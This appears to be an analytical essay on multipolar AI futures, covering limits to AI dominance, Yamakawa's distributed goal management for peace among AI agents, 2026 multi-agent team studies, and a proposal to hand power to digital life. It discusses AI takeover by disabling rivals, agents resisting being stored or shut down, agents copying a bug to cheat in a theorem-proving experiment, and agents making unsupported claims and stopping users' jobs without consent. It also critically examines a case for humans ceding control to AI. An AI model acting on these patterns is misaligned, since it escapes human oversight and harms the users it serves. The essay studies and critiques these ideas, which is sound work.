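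If each extra step of foresight doubles the computing required, seeing *n* steps ahead takes 2ⁿ units of computing, and an agent with *C* units can see log₂ *C* steps ahead. Multiplying its computing power by *k* adds only log₂ *k* steps. An agent that could see 30 steps ahead would need about a thousand times the computing power to see 40. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need "overwhelming superiority at exponential scales" to be sure of an advantage.

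Returns are much better than logarithmic for problems whose cost grows polynomially, which Takahashi mentions. If the cost grows as *n*³, a thousand times the computing power raises foresight tenfold, from 30 steps to 300. Even problems that look exponential can turn out to be easier. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic have produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Such a problem may still be very hard, but nobody can assume that its cost is exponential.

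Agents can also settle for good guesses. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer will ever search through every possible game of chess, yet programs play superbly with modest computing power. Even a small lead in foresight can be enough to win. A chess player who consistently sees a little further than an opponent wins nearly all of their games.

Takahashi's argument is strongest where measurement limits prediction. To dominate, an agent has to predict both its rivals and its surroundings. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting data keep growing. If they double every day, forecasting one more day requires data twice as precise, and no algorithm can remove that requirement.

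However, an agent needs a large lead only briefly. Takahashi calls this exception a "frozen accident", in which an agent gains a temporary lead through a lucky gain in resources and makes it permanent before the others catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how the winner can do this by using threats or military force to stop every rival AI programme.

### Agents spread across the world

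An agent's physical size also limits its speed. Light takes about 36 milliseconds to travel the 10,900 kilometres from Tokyo to New York, so an agent with half its mind in each city needs at least that long to combine information from both halves. An agent that fits inside a building 100 metres long can do this about a hundred thousand times faster. Controlling most of the world's computers is therefore little help in a contest that lasts a millisecond.

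An agent could avoid the delay by stationing copies of itself everywhere, but copies that follow a common plan have to keep one another informed. Takahashi uses two theorems from computer science to show that their ability to do this is limited.

Under the CAP theorem, computers that hold copies of the same data cannot guarantee all three of consistency (every copy gives the latest answer), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working when the network splits). If the cable between Tokyo and New York breaks, the New York computer can either act on information that may be out of date or wait for the repair.

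The FLP theorem, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985, states that if messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the rest will agree in finite time. The others cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one, so they never know whether to keep waiting. Takahashi accepts that real systems usually get around both problems by waiting for a failure to clear, but an agent under attack may not have time to wait.

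Both theorems matter only to copies that need to agree before they act. Copies of the same AI start out with the same goals, so they could follow standing orders and share information later, as naval captains did before radio. Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives could be much more centralised than human organisations, because their members can exchange so much information so quickly. Locality limits how fast a worldwide agent can think as a single mind, but it doesn't prevent a million copies from fighting on the same side.

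### Whether interdependence makes the ecosystem robust

In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a paper for the January 2026 workshop in Singapore, Inoue sorts the scenarios by Aristotle's forms of government, which depend on how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or their own. A singleton is rule by one, either a philosopher king if alignment succeeds or a tyrant if it fails. A multipolar world is rule by a few. Inoue expects an oligarchy, because competition pushes each ruler to neglect everyone else, and considers a public-spirited aristocracy "highly improbable". An ecosystem is rule by many, which could be mob rule or a "polity", Aristotle's name for rule by many for the common good.

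Inoue assumes that nearly all conceivable futures fall into one of these three scenarios, citing Takahashi's 2018 paper and a 2025 sequel on the AI Alignment Network's blog, *AGI and the localization risks beyond the scaling race*. The scenarios no longer include the upper-bound scenario.

Inoue considers the ecosystem the most desirable of the three and calls its good version "theoretically robust". The argument rests on instrumental convergence. An AI that needs a network to achieve its goals, whatever they are, has a reason to keep the network stable. Inoue concedes that things could still go wrong if agents grab short-term gains, exhaust shared resources or spread one another's errors.

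Genewein and colleagues describe a small example of such spreading in an experiment where AI agents proved theorems for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents protested and organised a boycott, but they had no power to punish the agents that cheated. In 2024, Takahashi's organisation treated stability as an unsolved problem, and Takahashi listed a project to investigate whether systems of humans, AI and superintelligence have stable solutions.

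Even if the network is stable, its stability may not depend on people. Natural ecosystems, to which Inoue compares the scenario, outlast many of their species. An AI that designs chips may need one that runs a factory, which may need one that runs a power station, so each has a reason to protect the others. They have a reason to protect people only if people do something that the network can't easily replace. At present people do, since they build the power stations and repair the machines, but that could end once robots do the work. The economy of 1900 depended on horses, and it survived when machines replaced them.

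Takahashi's description already has this problem. In it, the ecosystem is unstoppable because people depend on AI. He adds that AI will depend on people too, but gives no reason why that would last. If only people were dependent, the AIs would have leverage over them. Aristotle's polity served the common good of its citizens, a minority who governed women, slaves and foreigners. A polity of AIs could similarly be fair to its members and treat humans as outsiders.

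*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a lasting balance of power among AIs "fares badly for human empowerment" and access to resources. One reason is competition, because a company that prefers to leave some decisions to people would lose to rivals whose AIs decide everything faster. Peacekeeping mechanisms might prevent wars between agents without changing this pressure.

### One dominant AI or many

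Only a few organisations can afford to build the strongest AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which were becoming smaller and more widely distributed, with AI, which is moving into ever larger data centres. It also warns that the United States is falling behind on open-weight models, which anyone can run, and that closed models face growing restrictions.

Concentration of power among a few actors is still some way from domination by one. Amodei estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more investment and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If everyone keeps to that pace, a six-month lead means having about three times as much effective computing power. In Takahashi's example, where each extra step of foresight doubles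 the computing power needed, that is enough for less than two extra steps.

Abilities also become cheap quickly. If the cost of running a given task falls fourfold each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. That fits Takahashi's assumption that inventions spread, but they would spread too slowly to stop an agent that needs only a few months to secure its position.

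Countries without a leading AI company may also be able to build on other companies' models. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Sovereign AI After Fugu* suggests that Japan could use a trusted layer of software to combine and check several models, and swap one for another when necessary, without having to match the largest American or Chinese developers. This would make Japan less dependent on any single supplier, but the software would have no models to use if all the suppliers cut off access.

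Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a world of many agents is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale and the leaders are close together. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues more modestly that none of the standard arguments for domination by a single AI is certain. It grants that an AI could gain permanent control if it quickly went from human level to superintelligence and could disable its competitors.

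The main uncertainty is therefore what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that differences between AIs would probably compound until one dominates. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such improvement would accelerate rapidly or fizzle out, and there is no precedent to base an estimate on. If growth compounds, a lead of a few months could become enormous, and Takahashi's assumption that imbalances even out would fail.

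The number of agents can also be misleading, because a million copies of one model may share the same goals and faults. If those copies work for one company, they are closer to a singleton's workforce than to an ecosystem. If each such group counts as one competitor, the world of late 2026 has a handful of them. In Takahashi's terms, it is heading for the multipolar scenario, because nobody has shown that technical limits would stop one competitor from pulling ahead of the others.

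*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* explains that if one AI will rule, its makers have only one chance to align it, and it matters greatly that the team that knows how to do so finishes first. If there are several AIs of similar strength, the others might contain one that goes wrong, provided they are willing and able to do so without destroying everything else.

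## Conditions for peace in a society of AI agents

Several AIs of similar strength might restrain one that goes wrong, but they might also go to war. In a 2019 paper on peacekeeping, Yamakawa asks how a society of AI agents could avoid war. He starts from the danger that people already pose to one another as technology gives more and more of them the means to kill everyone.

### The half-life of humanity

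In the 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa compared the past to a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear. People may kill one another, but they are very unlikely to wipe themselves out. Powerful technology turns the field into a small room full of bombs, where anyone who sets one off kills everybody. People in the room could watch one another if there were ten of them, but not if there were ten billion. Defences also improve, but they tend to come later than the weapons, so Yamakawa expected periods when attackers have the advantage.

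The idea of a half-life puts a number on this. Suppose that *N* actors are able to destroy humanity, and that each has the same small probability *p* of doing so in any given year, independently of the others. The chance *h* that at least one of them does it that year is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ *Np*,

and humanity's half-life is about 0.693/*h* years. Yamakawa suggested 10 million actors but gave no figure for *p*, so the one-in-a-billion chance behind the earlier half-life of 69 years is purely an illustration. To raise that half-life to 1,000 years, either the number of actors would have to fall to about 700,000 or *p* would have to fall to about one in 14 billion.

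Yamakawa doubted the value of such a calculation because it leaves out anyone who tries to stop the attackers. But the risk when nobody stops them is the reason to want a peacekeeper. If a peacekeeper stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk in the example would drop from 1% to 0.01% and the half-life would rise to about 6,900 years. A hundredfold increase in the number of actors would cancel the gain.

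The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently. This is roughly true of people, but ten million copies of one AI model might all do the same thing in the same situation. The number of separate chances of disaster would then be closer to one than to ten million, which is reassuring only if the model is sound.

### Three conditions for AI peacekeeping

Yamakawa argues in the 2019 paper that institutions such as the United Nations have helped keep the peace but have not ended war, and that advanced AI could do better. He sketches a society of AI agents that observes what individuals and groups value, provides them with benefits, arbitrates their conflicts based on values that all of humanity shares, and persuades and educates people.

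To keep the peace among humans, the AI system must run continuously and stably, and it must have some way to intervene on the basis of common values. This presupposes at least a minimum common value that all of human society can agree on. Yamakawa investigates only the stability of the AI system. He considers it necessary because humans can control less of a system as it gets faster, so the system has to stay stable without their help.

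The other two conditions, common values and intervention, are at least as hard to meet. Yamakawa mentions the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for areas such as poverty, health and climate, as candidates for common values. Governments have endorsed all the goals, but it is harder to agree on what to sacrifice when economic growth and the climate conflict, which an arbitrator would have to decide. Yamakawa also doesn't say how the AI would intervene if a country ignored its ruling. Persuasion and education pose another problem, because an AI that shapes what people value could create the agreement that is supposed to guide it.

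Even if the paper's argument succeeds, it shows only that AI agents could live in peace with one another, and they could do that while treating people badly.

Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) reprinted Yamakawa's paper in *Artificial Superintelligence*, a collection about coordination. In their preface, they describe the subject as coordination among AI developers, for example so that developers can slow down when necessary. Yamakawa's paper is unusual in the collection because the parties that need to coordinate are the AIs.

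### The terraforming thought experiment

Yamakawa imagines that humans have sent a group of intelligent machines to an unknown planet to make it habitable before settlers arrive. The machines have found energy and other resources, and they can build more machines in factories. He chose this science-fiction setting to simplify the structure of human conflicts and to keep people's personal histories from biasing their thinking. He also believes that settling other planets would improve humanity's chances of survival.

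Scarcity alone doesn't cause conflict. Yamakawa's example is an AI agent that tests many settings of a program in parallel to find which one scores highest in a game. All the settings need computing time, but no conflict arises because a single planner allocates it and no setting has a goal of its own.

The terraforming machines have to spread out and make their own decisions. Each one has limited processing power and must respond quickly to whatever is in front of it. An accident could destroy any of them, and a group that relied on one central machine could be lost with it.

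Each agent breaks the common goal down into sub-goals that suit its body, task and surroundings. One might melt ice while another plants moss. Yamakawa calls an agent's network of sub-goals its "local values". An agent that kept changing its sub-goals would never finish anything, so it also needs to keep them stable. It needs to protect its hardware too, because it can't do its task well if it often breaks down. This is instrumental convergence, and here it arises from agents faithfully pursuing a goal that humans chose. Yamakawa warns that the drive to survive sometimes becomes too dominant.

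He thinks the drive would be weaker for software than for hardware, since the society can store a program using few resources and restart it later. But the society restarts only programs useful for the common goal. An agent whose local values have drifted from that goal could expect to stay switched off, and then nobody would pursue what it cares about. It would have a reason to resist being stored even if it did not fear death.

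### Why the agents cannot simply trust one another

The agents would live in peace if each could believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals". Yamakawa defines a socially acceptable goal as one that contributes to the common goals and doesn't conflict in practice with any other agent's local values. Even if every agent's goals are acceptable, an agent that wrongly suspects its neighbour may still prepare for a fight. Yamakawa identifies three obstacles to this trust.

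A connection failure can prevent the agents from communicating. An agent that keeps working during the failure could break an agreement it hasn't heard about yet. Like Takahashi, Yamakawa cites the CAP theorem to explain this problem.

Agents may also fail to understand one another. Those with different bodies, experience and abilities can draw different conclusions from the same goal. If the goal is to keep a valley damp, an agent that grows moss might plan to spray it lightly every morning, while an agent that digs canals might plan to flood it.

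Even if they communicate and understand perfectly, checking for conflicts takes a lot of computation. Yamakawa doesn't calculate how much, but a simple illustration shows how it grows. If *N* agents have *g* goals each, the number of pairs of goals that belong to different agents is

*N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *g*².

Comparing each agent's goals with every other agent's takes 495,000 comparisons for 100 agents with 10 goals each, and about 50 million for 1,000 agents. To find out whether two goals conflict, an agent may have to work out what would happen if both were achieved. If that takes a second, 50 million comparisons take about 19 months of computing. The 1,000 agents could share the work and finish in about 14 hours, provided that no agent changed a goal in the meantime.

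Three agents' goals can also conflict even when every pair is compatible. For example, each may want 40% of the water from a spring, which is enough for any two of them but not for all three. Checking every group of three among 100 agents takes about 162 million comparisons. The agents could skip many of these, because a moss farm and a mine on opposite sides of the planet rarely affect each other.

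Yamakawa expects agents that can't check everyone's goals to judge by appearance. Two machines that look alike probably come from the same design and have similar goals. If they also operate in similar places, they probably have similar interests. Similar agents therefore form groups. Such a group has few internal conflicts and works efficiently, which helps its members survive and tends to make them even more alike. Their similarity also makes the group vulnerable, because a change in the environment that harms one member is likely to harm them all.

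The groups then compete for limited resources. Agents favour members of their own group and ignore or block outsiders. As the conflict deepens, each side devotes more resources to attack and defence, leaving less for terraforming. In the worst case, the fighting endangers the entire society. All this happens without any agent lying or rebelling, and every agent's goals originally came from the same instruction.

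### How distributed goal management would settle a dispute

Yamakawa's remedy is the distributed goal management system (DGMS), in which the agents supervise one another's goals. Suppose an ice mine on the planet yields 100 tonnes of water a day and two agents depend on it.

The process begins when the agents break the common goal into sub-goals. One agent reasons that settlers will need oxygen, which moss produces, and that its moss needs 80 tonnes of water a day. The other reasons that the project needs more machines, and that its factory needs 60 tonnes a day for cooling. Both sub-goals serve the common goal, but together they require 140 tonnes a day.

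The two agents share their goals with the rest of the society. A monitoring agent, which watches the local values of many others, detects that the mine can't supply both agents. Each agent is also supposed to check its own sub-goals against the common goal, a practice Yamakawa calls self-restraint.

A third agent then arbitrates. It estimates how valid and important each sub-goal is from how consistent the sub-goal is with the common goal and how much it contributes to it. If the factory is about to finish pumps that will double the mine's output, the arbitrator could give the factory its full 60 tonnes for ten days and leave the moss with 40, after which there will be plenty for both. Both agents must comply with the ruling.

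Sometimes the problem is an agent's goals. For example, an agent whose task is to cover a planet with moss might start to treat this as an end in itself, even on land where settlers will live. If it can't make its goals consistent again on its own, another agent recalculates its sub-goals and assigns it new ones.

Arbitration takes time, and the factory agent might already be draining the reserve that keeps the pipes from freezing. In an emergency, the system suspends actions that rest on questionable sub-goals and can temporarily shut down an agent. Yamakawa compares this to aircraft safety engineering. He adds that the society has to assign such roles according to what each agent can understand, since an arbitrator that knows nothing about moss can't judge how much water the moss needs.

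The system deals well with some of the obstacles. Emergency suspension limits the damage when messages arrive late, and careful assignment of roles reduces misunderstandings. But arbitration starts only after someone has noticed a conflict, so the work of searching for conflicts remains. In the 2024 paper, which reuses the system for a society of digital life, Yamakawa relies on ample computing power for this work. That may not be enough, because smarter agents are also likely to have more complicated plans to check.

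Yamakawa didn't build or simulate the system. He points out that researchers have worked on the underlying technology, multi-agent planning, since the early 1990s, but acknowledges that many technical issues remain. The paper describes what a peaceful society of agents would have to do, but gives much less evidence that agents could do it.

### Why humans are said to find peace harder

Yamakawa thinks AI agents have a better chance of peace than people, mainly for biological reasons. Human death is irreversible, so people compete for whatever keeps them alive. Even reliable hibernation wouldn't completely end this competition, because people might fear that they would never wake up or that society would forget them.

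People also depend on others of their own kind to reproduce. A species needs a minimum population to avoid extinction, so its members have a reason to help one another and to compete with other species. AI agents can build offspring from any design, so they have no such reason to multiply their own type.

People can describe their goals to one another, but nobody can be sure that they mean what they say. Contracts help when a court can enforce them, but countries have no such court above them. Yamakawa cites uncertainty about others' intentions as the reason almost all countries have armed forces. He writes that AI agents that use the same communication devices and share a common goal would have no need for suspicion, except in cases of failure or hacking.

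The argument about species explains little about war, because humans have fought all their wars against other humans. Yamakawa's better explanation is that people prefer those who resemble them and form rival groups, but he expects AI agents to form such groups too unless DGMS prevents it. The argument about intentions depends on who builds the agents. Machines from a single space programme might well share a design and a goal, but AIs built by competing companies or hostile armies would have as much reason to distrust each other as their owners do.

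Being able to copy itself may make an agent less anxious about losing one body, but it also lets the agent multiply its demand for computers and electricity within hours. Yamakawa argues that majority voting makes no sense among programs that can duplicate themselves, because whoever made the most copies would win. He would instead have the agents propose a variety of plans, predict how much each would contribute to the common goal, and choose the best.

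Yamakawa also hopes that people and AI could come to trust each other. People trust those who seem to share their goals and have the ability and enthusiasm to pursue them, and an advanced AI could meet these conditions better than any animal. He suggests that if the people around it raised it rather like a foster child, it might learn enough of their values to become a "trusted comrade".

### Honest agents with a human goal

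Yamakawa stipulates that the agents act in good faith, meaning they never pretend, lie or betray, and that they keep a goal humans chose for them. Alignment researchers are trying to achieve much the same thing, so the thought experiment assumes that a large part of the problem is already solved.

Yamakawa assumes that the agents are honest and share a goal. If even these agents can drift into conflict, dishonest agents with different goals surely can, so the assumptions strengthen his warning. But they weaken his remedy, because a system that keeps the peace among honest agents may fail as soon as one of them lies.

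Suppose that the arbitrator in the water dispute divides the 100 tonnes in proportion to what each agent says it needs. If both tell the truth, the factory gets about 43 tonnes. If the factory agent claims to need 90 tonnes instead of 60, it gets 53. The moss agent then has a reason to exaggerate too, and soon the arbitrator can no longer tell what either agent needs. Water meters and inspections would help, as would copying an agent and testing its behavior in a simulation. But these are methods for controlling untrusted agents, and the 2019 paper doesn't develop them.

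The assumption that the goal stays fixed also conflicts with Yamakawa's later view that advanced AI will probably drift from the goals people give it towards its own survival. DGMS checks each agent's sub-goals against the common goal but does not protect the common goal itself. The agents might gradually come to interpret "make the planet habitable" as "keep the machines running until the settlers come". If the monitors and arbitrators drifted in the same direction, they would judge every sub-goal consistent with the common goal. The society would remain peaceful, but the settlers might arrive on a planet without breathable air.

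The setting is also a planet without humans, so every dispute over water is between agents. On Earth, even AI agents that had no disputes with one another could compete with humans for land and energy.

### Who arbitrates the arbitrators

Yamakawa proposes that when two agents disagree, "another appropriate" agent should decide. He doesn't explain who chooses this agent or what happens if it is biased. If a second arbitrator reviewed the ruling, its decision would need review too.

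Human courts function despite the same difficulty. Appeals end at a supreme court, whose rulings take effect because officials, police and most citizens follow them. If a judge openly ruled for a friend, people might stop obeying. AI agents could similarly restrain an arbitrator if enough of them could recognise a bad ruling and refuse to carry it out. That seems possible, but Yamakawa's system requires the parties to comply, and he doesn't describe a right of appeal.

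The society could instead choose arbitrators by lot or have several decide together. These methods work only if the candidates differ from one another. Nine copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake, and a faction that could easily copy itself could fill the pool of candidates.

An agent with emergency powers to suspend others for holding questionable goals could use them against its rivals, and even a quick, temporary shutdown might last long enough for it to take over their resources. Emergency rule in human countries carries a similar risk. Time limits on suspensions would help, but someone would have to enforce them against the agents that hold these powers.

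### Torres's friendly supersingleton

Yamakawa compares the plan with the "friendly supersingleton" of Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about threats to human survival. Torres worries about the same spread of destructive power, and argues that it also weakens states' ability to enforce the law, so even mass surveillance would not be enough. Torres's proposed solution is a global authority run by a friendly superintelligence. Yamakawa summarises this in the 2024 paper as humanity gaining security in exchange for giving up its right to govern.

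According to the 2019 paper, a universal AI arbitrator would reduce the risk of human extinction in both proposals. Yamakawa sees technology as the main difference. Torres's proposal relies on future inventions, whereas a distributed system of agents could build on existing ones and would keep working if some parts failed. Part of this system could start as a conventional AI system with human operators, although the final form should be worldwide and almost autonomous.

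If the arbitrators' rulings bind every agent and the system can suspend any that disobeys, the system is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to. Spreading the system over thousands of machines protects it against breakdowns but doesn't limit its power. Planning software already exists, but both proposals also need AI that reliably keeps to human values, which has not yet been invented.

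A gradual start with human operators would at least let people discover faults while they could still correct them. Yamakawa recognises that it would also create the new problem of keeping the arbitration faithful to the common value when the operators might influence it for their own purposes. For example, a government that ran the arbitrator in its own border dispute would be strongly tempted to influence the outcome in its favour.

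### AI teams that share a goal

AI agents are now capable enough to test these ideas in ordinary work, which they were not when Yamakawa wrote the paper. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same language model. Their software teams had one manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. All the agents cooperated towards a shared goal and none had an adversarial role, so the setting is quite close to Yamakawa's. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

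In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to choose between the two targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

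Teams usually chose less safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views. The gaps there ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Greater ability therefore did not reliably make the teams safer or less safe.

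The researchers also gave agents ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. Teams of eleven or twelve agents running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that another Claude model rated as less ethical than those of a single agent. The gap was smaller for most of the newer models.

The teams did not fight, and Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, excused it or passed it on. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program,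 discovered the harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours account for 84% of the difference. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the news recommender.

Yamakawa's theory largely overlooks this kind of failure. DGMS checks for sub-goals that conflict with each other or with the common goal. A coder's sub-goal of loading the patient records correctly is acceptable, and so are the sub-goals of the other seven. But nobody has the sub-goal of making sure that the finished program saves patients.

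The remedies that worked resemble parts of DGMS. The most reliable was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, but on the recommender it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Group chats helped only sometimes, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety also failed to close the gap. That result casts some doubt on Yamakawa's system, which relies partly on each agent's self-restraint. It suggests that an AI society would need to appoint particular agents as monitors, which makes it more important to know who monitors them.

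### AI agents that serve different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents with no built-in common goal. Each agent served its own user, and all the users needed the same limited resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared these groups of agents with a single coordinating agent that served all the users.

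In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had a queue of computing jobs, but their shared overnight budget was too small to run every job. In another, programmers wanted their corrections included in a program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the agents had to move routine patients to other times. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome when agents in the teams could send messages.

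| Shared resource | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip. One user in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the team did.

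Some of these failures match Yamakawa's obstacles. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had read the request before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. This is a communication failure, even though the messages were delivered. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams kept the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block. At the clinic, when the facts arrived over several calls, the agent in charge knew everything it needed about the urgency for 57% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book properly.

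Other failures cast doubt on the assumption of good faith. In more than half of the personal assistant episodes with Claude models, agents made claims about people that their information didn't support, according to an AI judge that the researchers hadn't checked against human judgement. In at least 65% of the episodes with each of four models, at least one agent made a change that went against the special request. These agents may have been careless rather than deceitful, but their statements would still mislead an arbitrator that relied on them.

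Peace also did not guarantee good results. In the computing setting, OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. The group usually got more valuable work done in episodes with such interference than in those without it. A society of agents could also be free of conflict because most of its members are inactive. Many agents in large teams did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

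Neither study tests the 2019 argument directly. The agents ran on 2026 language models and did short office tasks. They couldn't reproduce, acquire weapons or gain much by surviving, and none of them ran a full DGMS. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether superintelligent agents would go to war. They show that current agents need more than a shared goal and a way to communicate to cooperate well, and that some of the difficulties can be fixed. With better instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams rose from 71% to 95% and overtook the coordinator, so dividing work among many agents doesn't necessarily make the results worse.

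Paliskara and colleagues also tried something close to Yamakawa's arbitrator. They added a team lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget. The lead improved results for every team size, and when they instructed it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. The lead had a basis for its decisions because the researchers had told it to get the most valuable work done, just as humans told Yamakawa's machines to terraform a planet. Agents that work for rival companies or countries share no such instruction, and their owners would have to agree on one before an arbitrator could apply it.

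## Handing technological power to digital life, and what is left for humans

In their 2023 preprint on the "life revolution", Yamakawa and Matsuo conclude that a society of AI agents might rule better than humans if it could keep the peace better. They propose that humans hand technological power to a society of digital life forms and then retire. These life forms are AI agents that can maintain and reproduce themselves in the physical world. Yamakawa and Matsuo argue for this mainly on behalf of life as a whole, and discuss humanity's future only near the end.

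### The case for handing over

By a "technological ruler", Yamakawa and Matsuo mean the life form, or group of life forms, whose technology gives it the most influence over the rest. At present this is humanity, or perhaps only the great powers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All life has the same ultimate goal, the survival of information.
2. Technology has made the world so small that a war among its rulers could destroy all life.
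3. Safe rulers of such a world must be the wisest beings in it, and they must not multiply exponentially, because growing populations fight over limited resources.
4. Humans multiply exponentially and will soon no longer be the wisest. Digital life can meet both requirements.
5. Humans should therefore hand over power, and help digital life to stand on its own.

The claim that rulers must be the wisest rests largely on an analogy. Humans control tigers and elephants, which are stronger, because humans are more intelligent. This is good evidence that intelligence brings power, but not that the ruled benefit, since tigers have fared badly under human control. People can also govern a technology without being the most expert in it, as elected governments do with nuclear weapons that few ministers could design. But ministers rely on advisers who are at most somewhat more intelligent than they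 are, while AI advisers might be far more intelligent and have interests of their own.

The authors concede that a handover may not be the best outcome for humanity. They call it the next best option if people are likely to squander the world's resources, fight a catastrophic war or lose power to AI anyway. The last case gives the strongest reason to hand over power voluntarily, because people who choose their successors can at least shape the successors' initial values. That is a reason to have a handover ready, but people who could still rule safely would gain little by carrying it out early.

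### Survival of information as life's goal

The argument for a universal goal starts from physics. Everything tends towards disorder, and Yamakawa and Matsuo see only two ways for something to remain stable. It can settle into its lowest energy state, as an atom does, or it can consume energy to keep repairing and copying itself. Life does the second, and it needs information about its structure to rebuild it. They admit this doesn't prove that life's goal is the survival of information, but they adopt that goal because they know of no other promising candidate.

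Even if the description of life is right, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to pursue this goal. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but a couple who use contraception are not making a mistake about what to value. The hope that a shared goal would prevent conflict doesn't justify this particular goal either, because machines that all aimed at human welfare would share a goal too.

They would presumably reply that advanced AI will drift towards pursuing survival whatever goal people give it. That prediction may be true, but people who believe it can still regard the drift as a disaster.

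The goal also leaves humans in a weak position. Under the proposed definition, the most important information is whatever makes the system of life more likely to survive changes in its environment. A vaccine recipe would probably qualify, but it is less clear that a haiku would. The goal, as proposed, does not require any particular species to carry the information. By this standard, life on Earth would have succeeded if information about it, including information about humans, reached the future in some form.

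Yamakawa had said something similar in the 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. His "very personal view" was that "surviving intelligence" is what deserves preserving. He imagined humanity meeting intelligent extraterrestrials and living among them. People would come to care about the aliens' survival as well as their own, and might eventually value the survival of intelligence more than that of the human race.

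Yamakawa also suggested that existential risk would fall dramatically if humanity saw its purpose as spreading intelligence through space. Artificial intelligence, genetically modified beings or even microbes that later evolved intelligence could do this. His model was the water bear, a tiny animal that can survive in space by hibernating. Life stored in a similar way might last for tens of thousands of years and start again on other planets. He acknowledged that this "literally means that we will be abandoning humanity", but hoped that humanity would live on in hibernation or as uploads, human minds copied into computers.

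The risk falls in this example because Yamakawa has changed what counts as a loss. Parents could reduce the risk of losing their children in the same way, by deciding that any children would do, but their own children would be no safer.

### Seventeen problems and their digital solutions

To show that digital life would rule more safely, Yamakawa and Matsuo use a type of diagram engineers developed to study failures. On the left they place the main problem, K-1, which is that technological rulers may destroy one another and everything else. They break it down into narrower problems, ending with seven concrete ones, K-11 to K-17. Each of the seven has a matching solution, S-11 to S-17, and on the right these solutions combine step by step into S-1, an answer to the main problem.

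The seven concrete solutions are things computers do better than biological bodies: digital life can build hardware to any design, test designs in simulation, share design data with everyone, communicate reliably, compute quickly, go dormant and store data cheaply. The table uses dormancy as an example, starting from the concrete problem it addresses and working up to the main problem.

| Number | Problem for biological life (K) | Solution in digital life (S) |
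|---|---|---|
| 16 | Intelligent individuals try to keep running, since nobody can restart them after death | Individuals can go dormant and run only when needed |
| 10 | Life preserves its information by keeping many similar individuals active, which is wasteful | Only the minimum necessary number are active |
| 5 | Rulers squander resources | Rulers are content with the resources they need |
| 3 | Populations that multiply exponentially compete destructively | Society creates varied individuals on demand and shares resources according to a common goal |
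| 1 | Rulers may destroy one another and the rest of life | Thrifty digital rulers keep society stable |

Suppose a society needs a volcano expert for one year in every hundred. A human society has to train and feed volcanologists throughout the century, but a digital society could save one expert as a file and run it only for the year it is needed, cutting the running time by 99%. If a digital society treated most of its members this way, it would need far less energy, and its members would have less to fight over.

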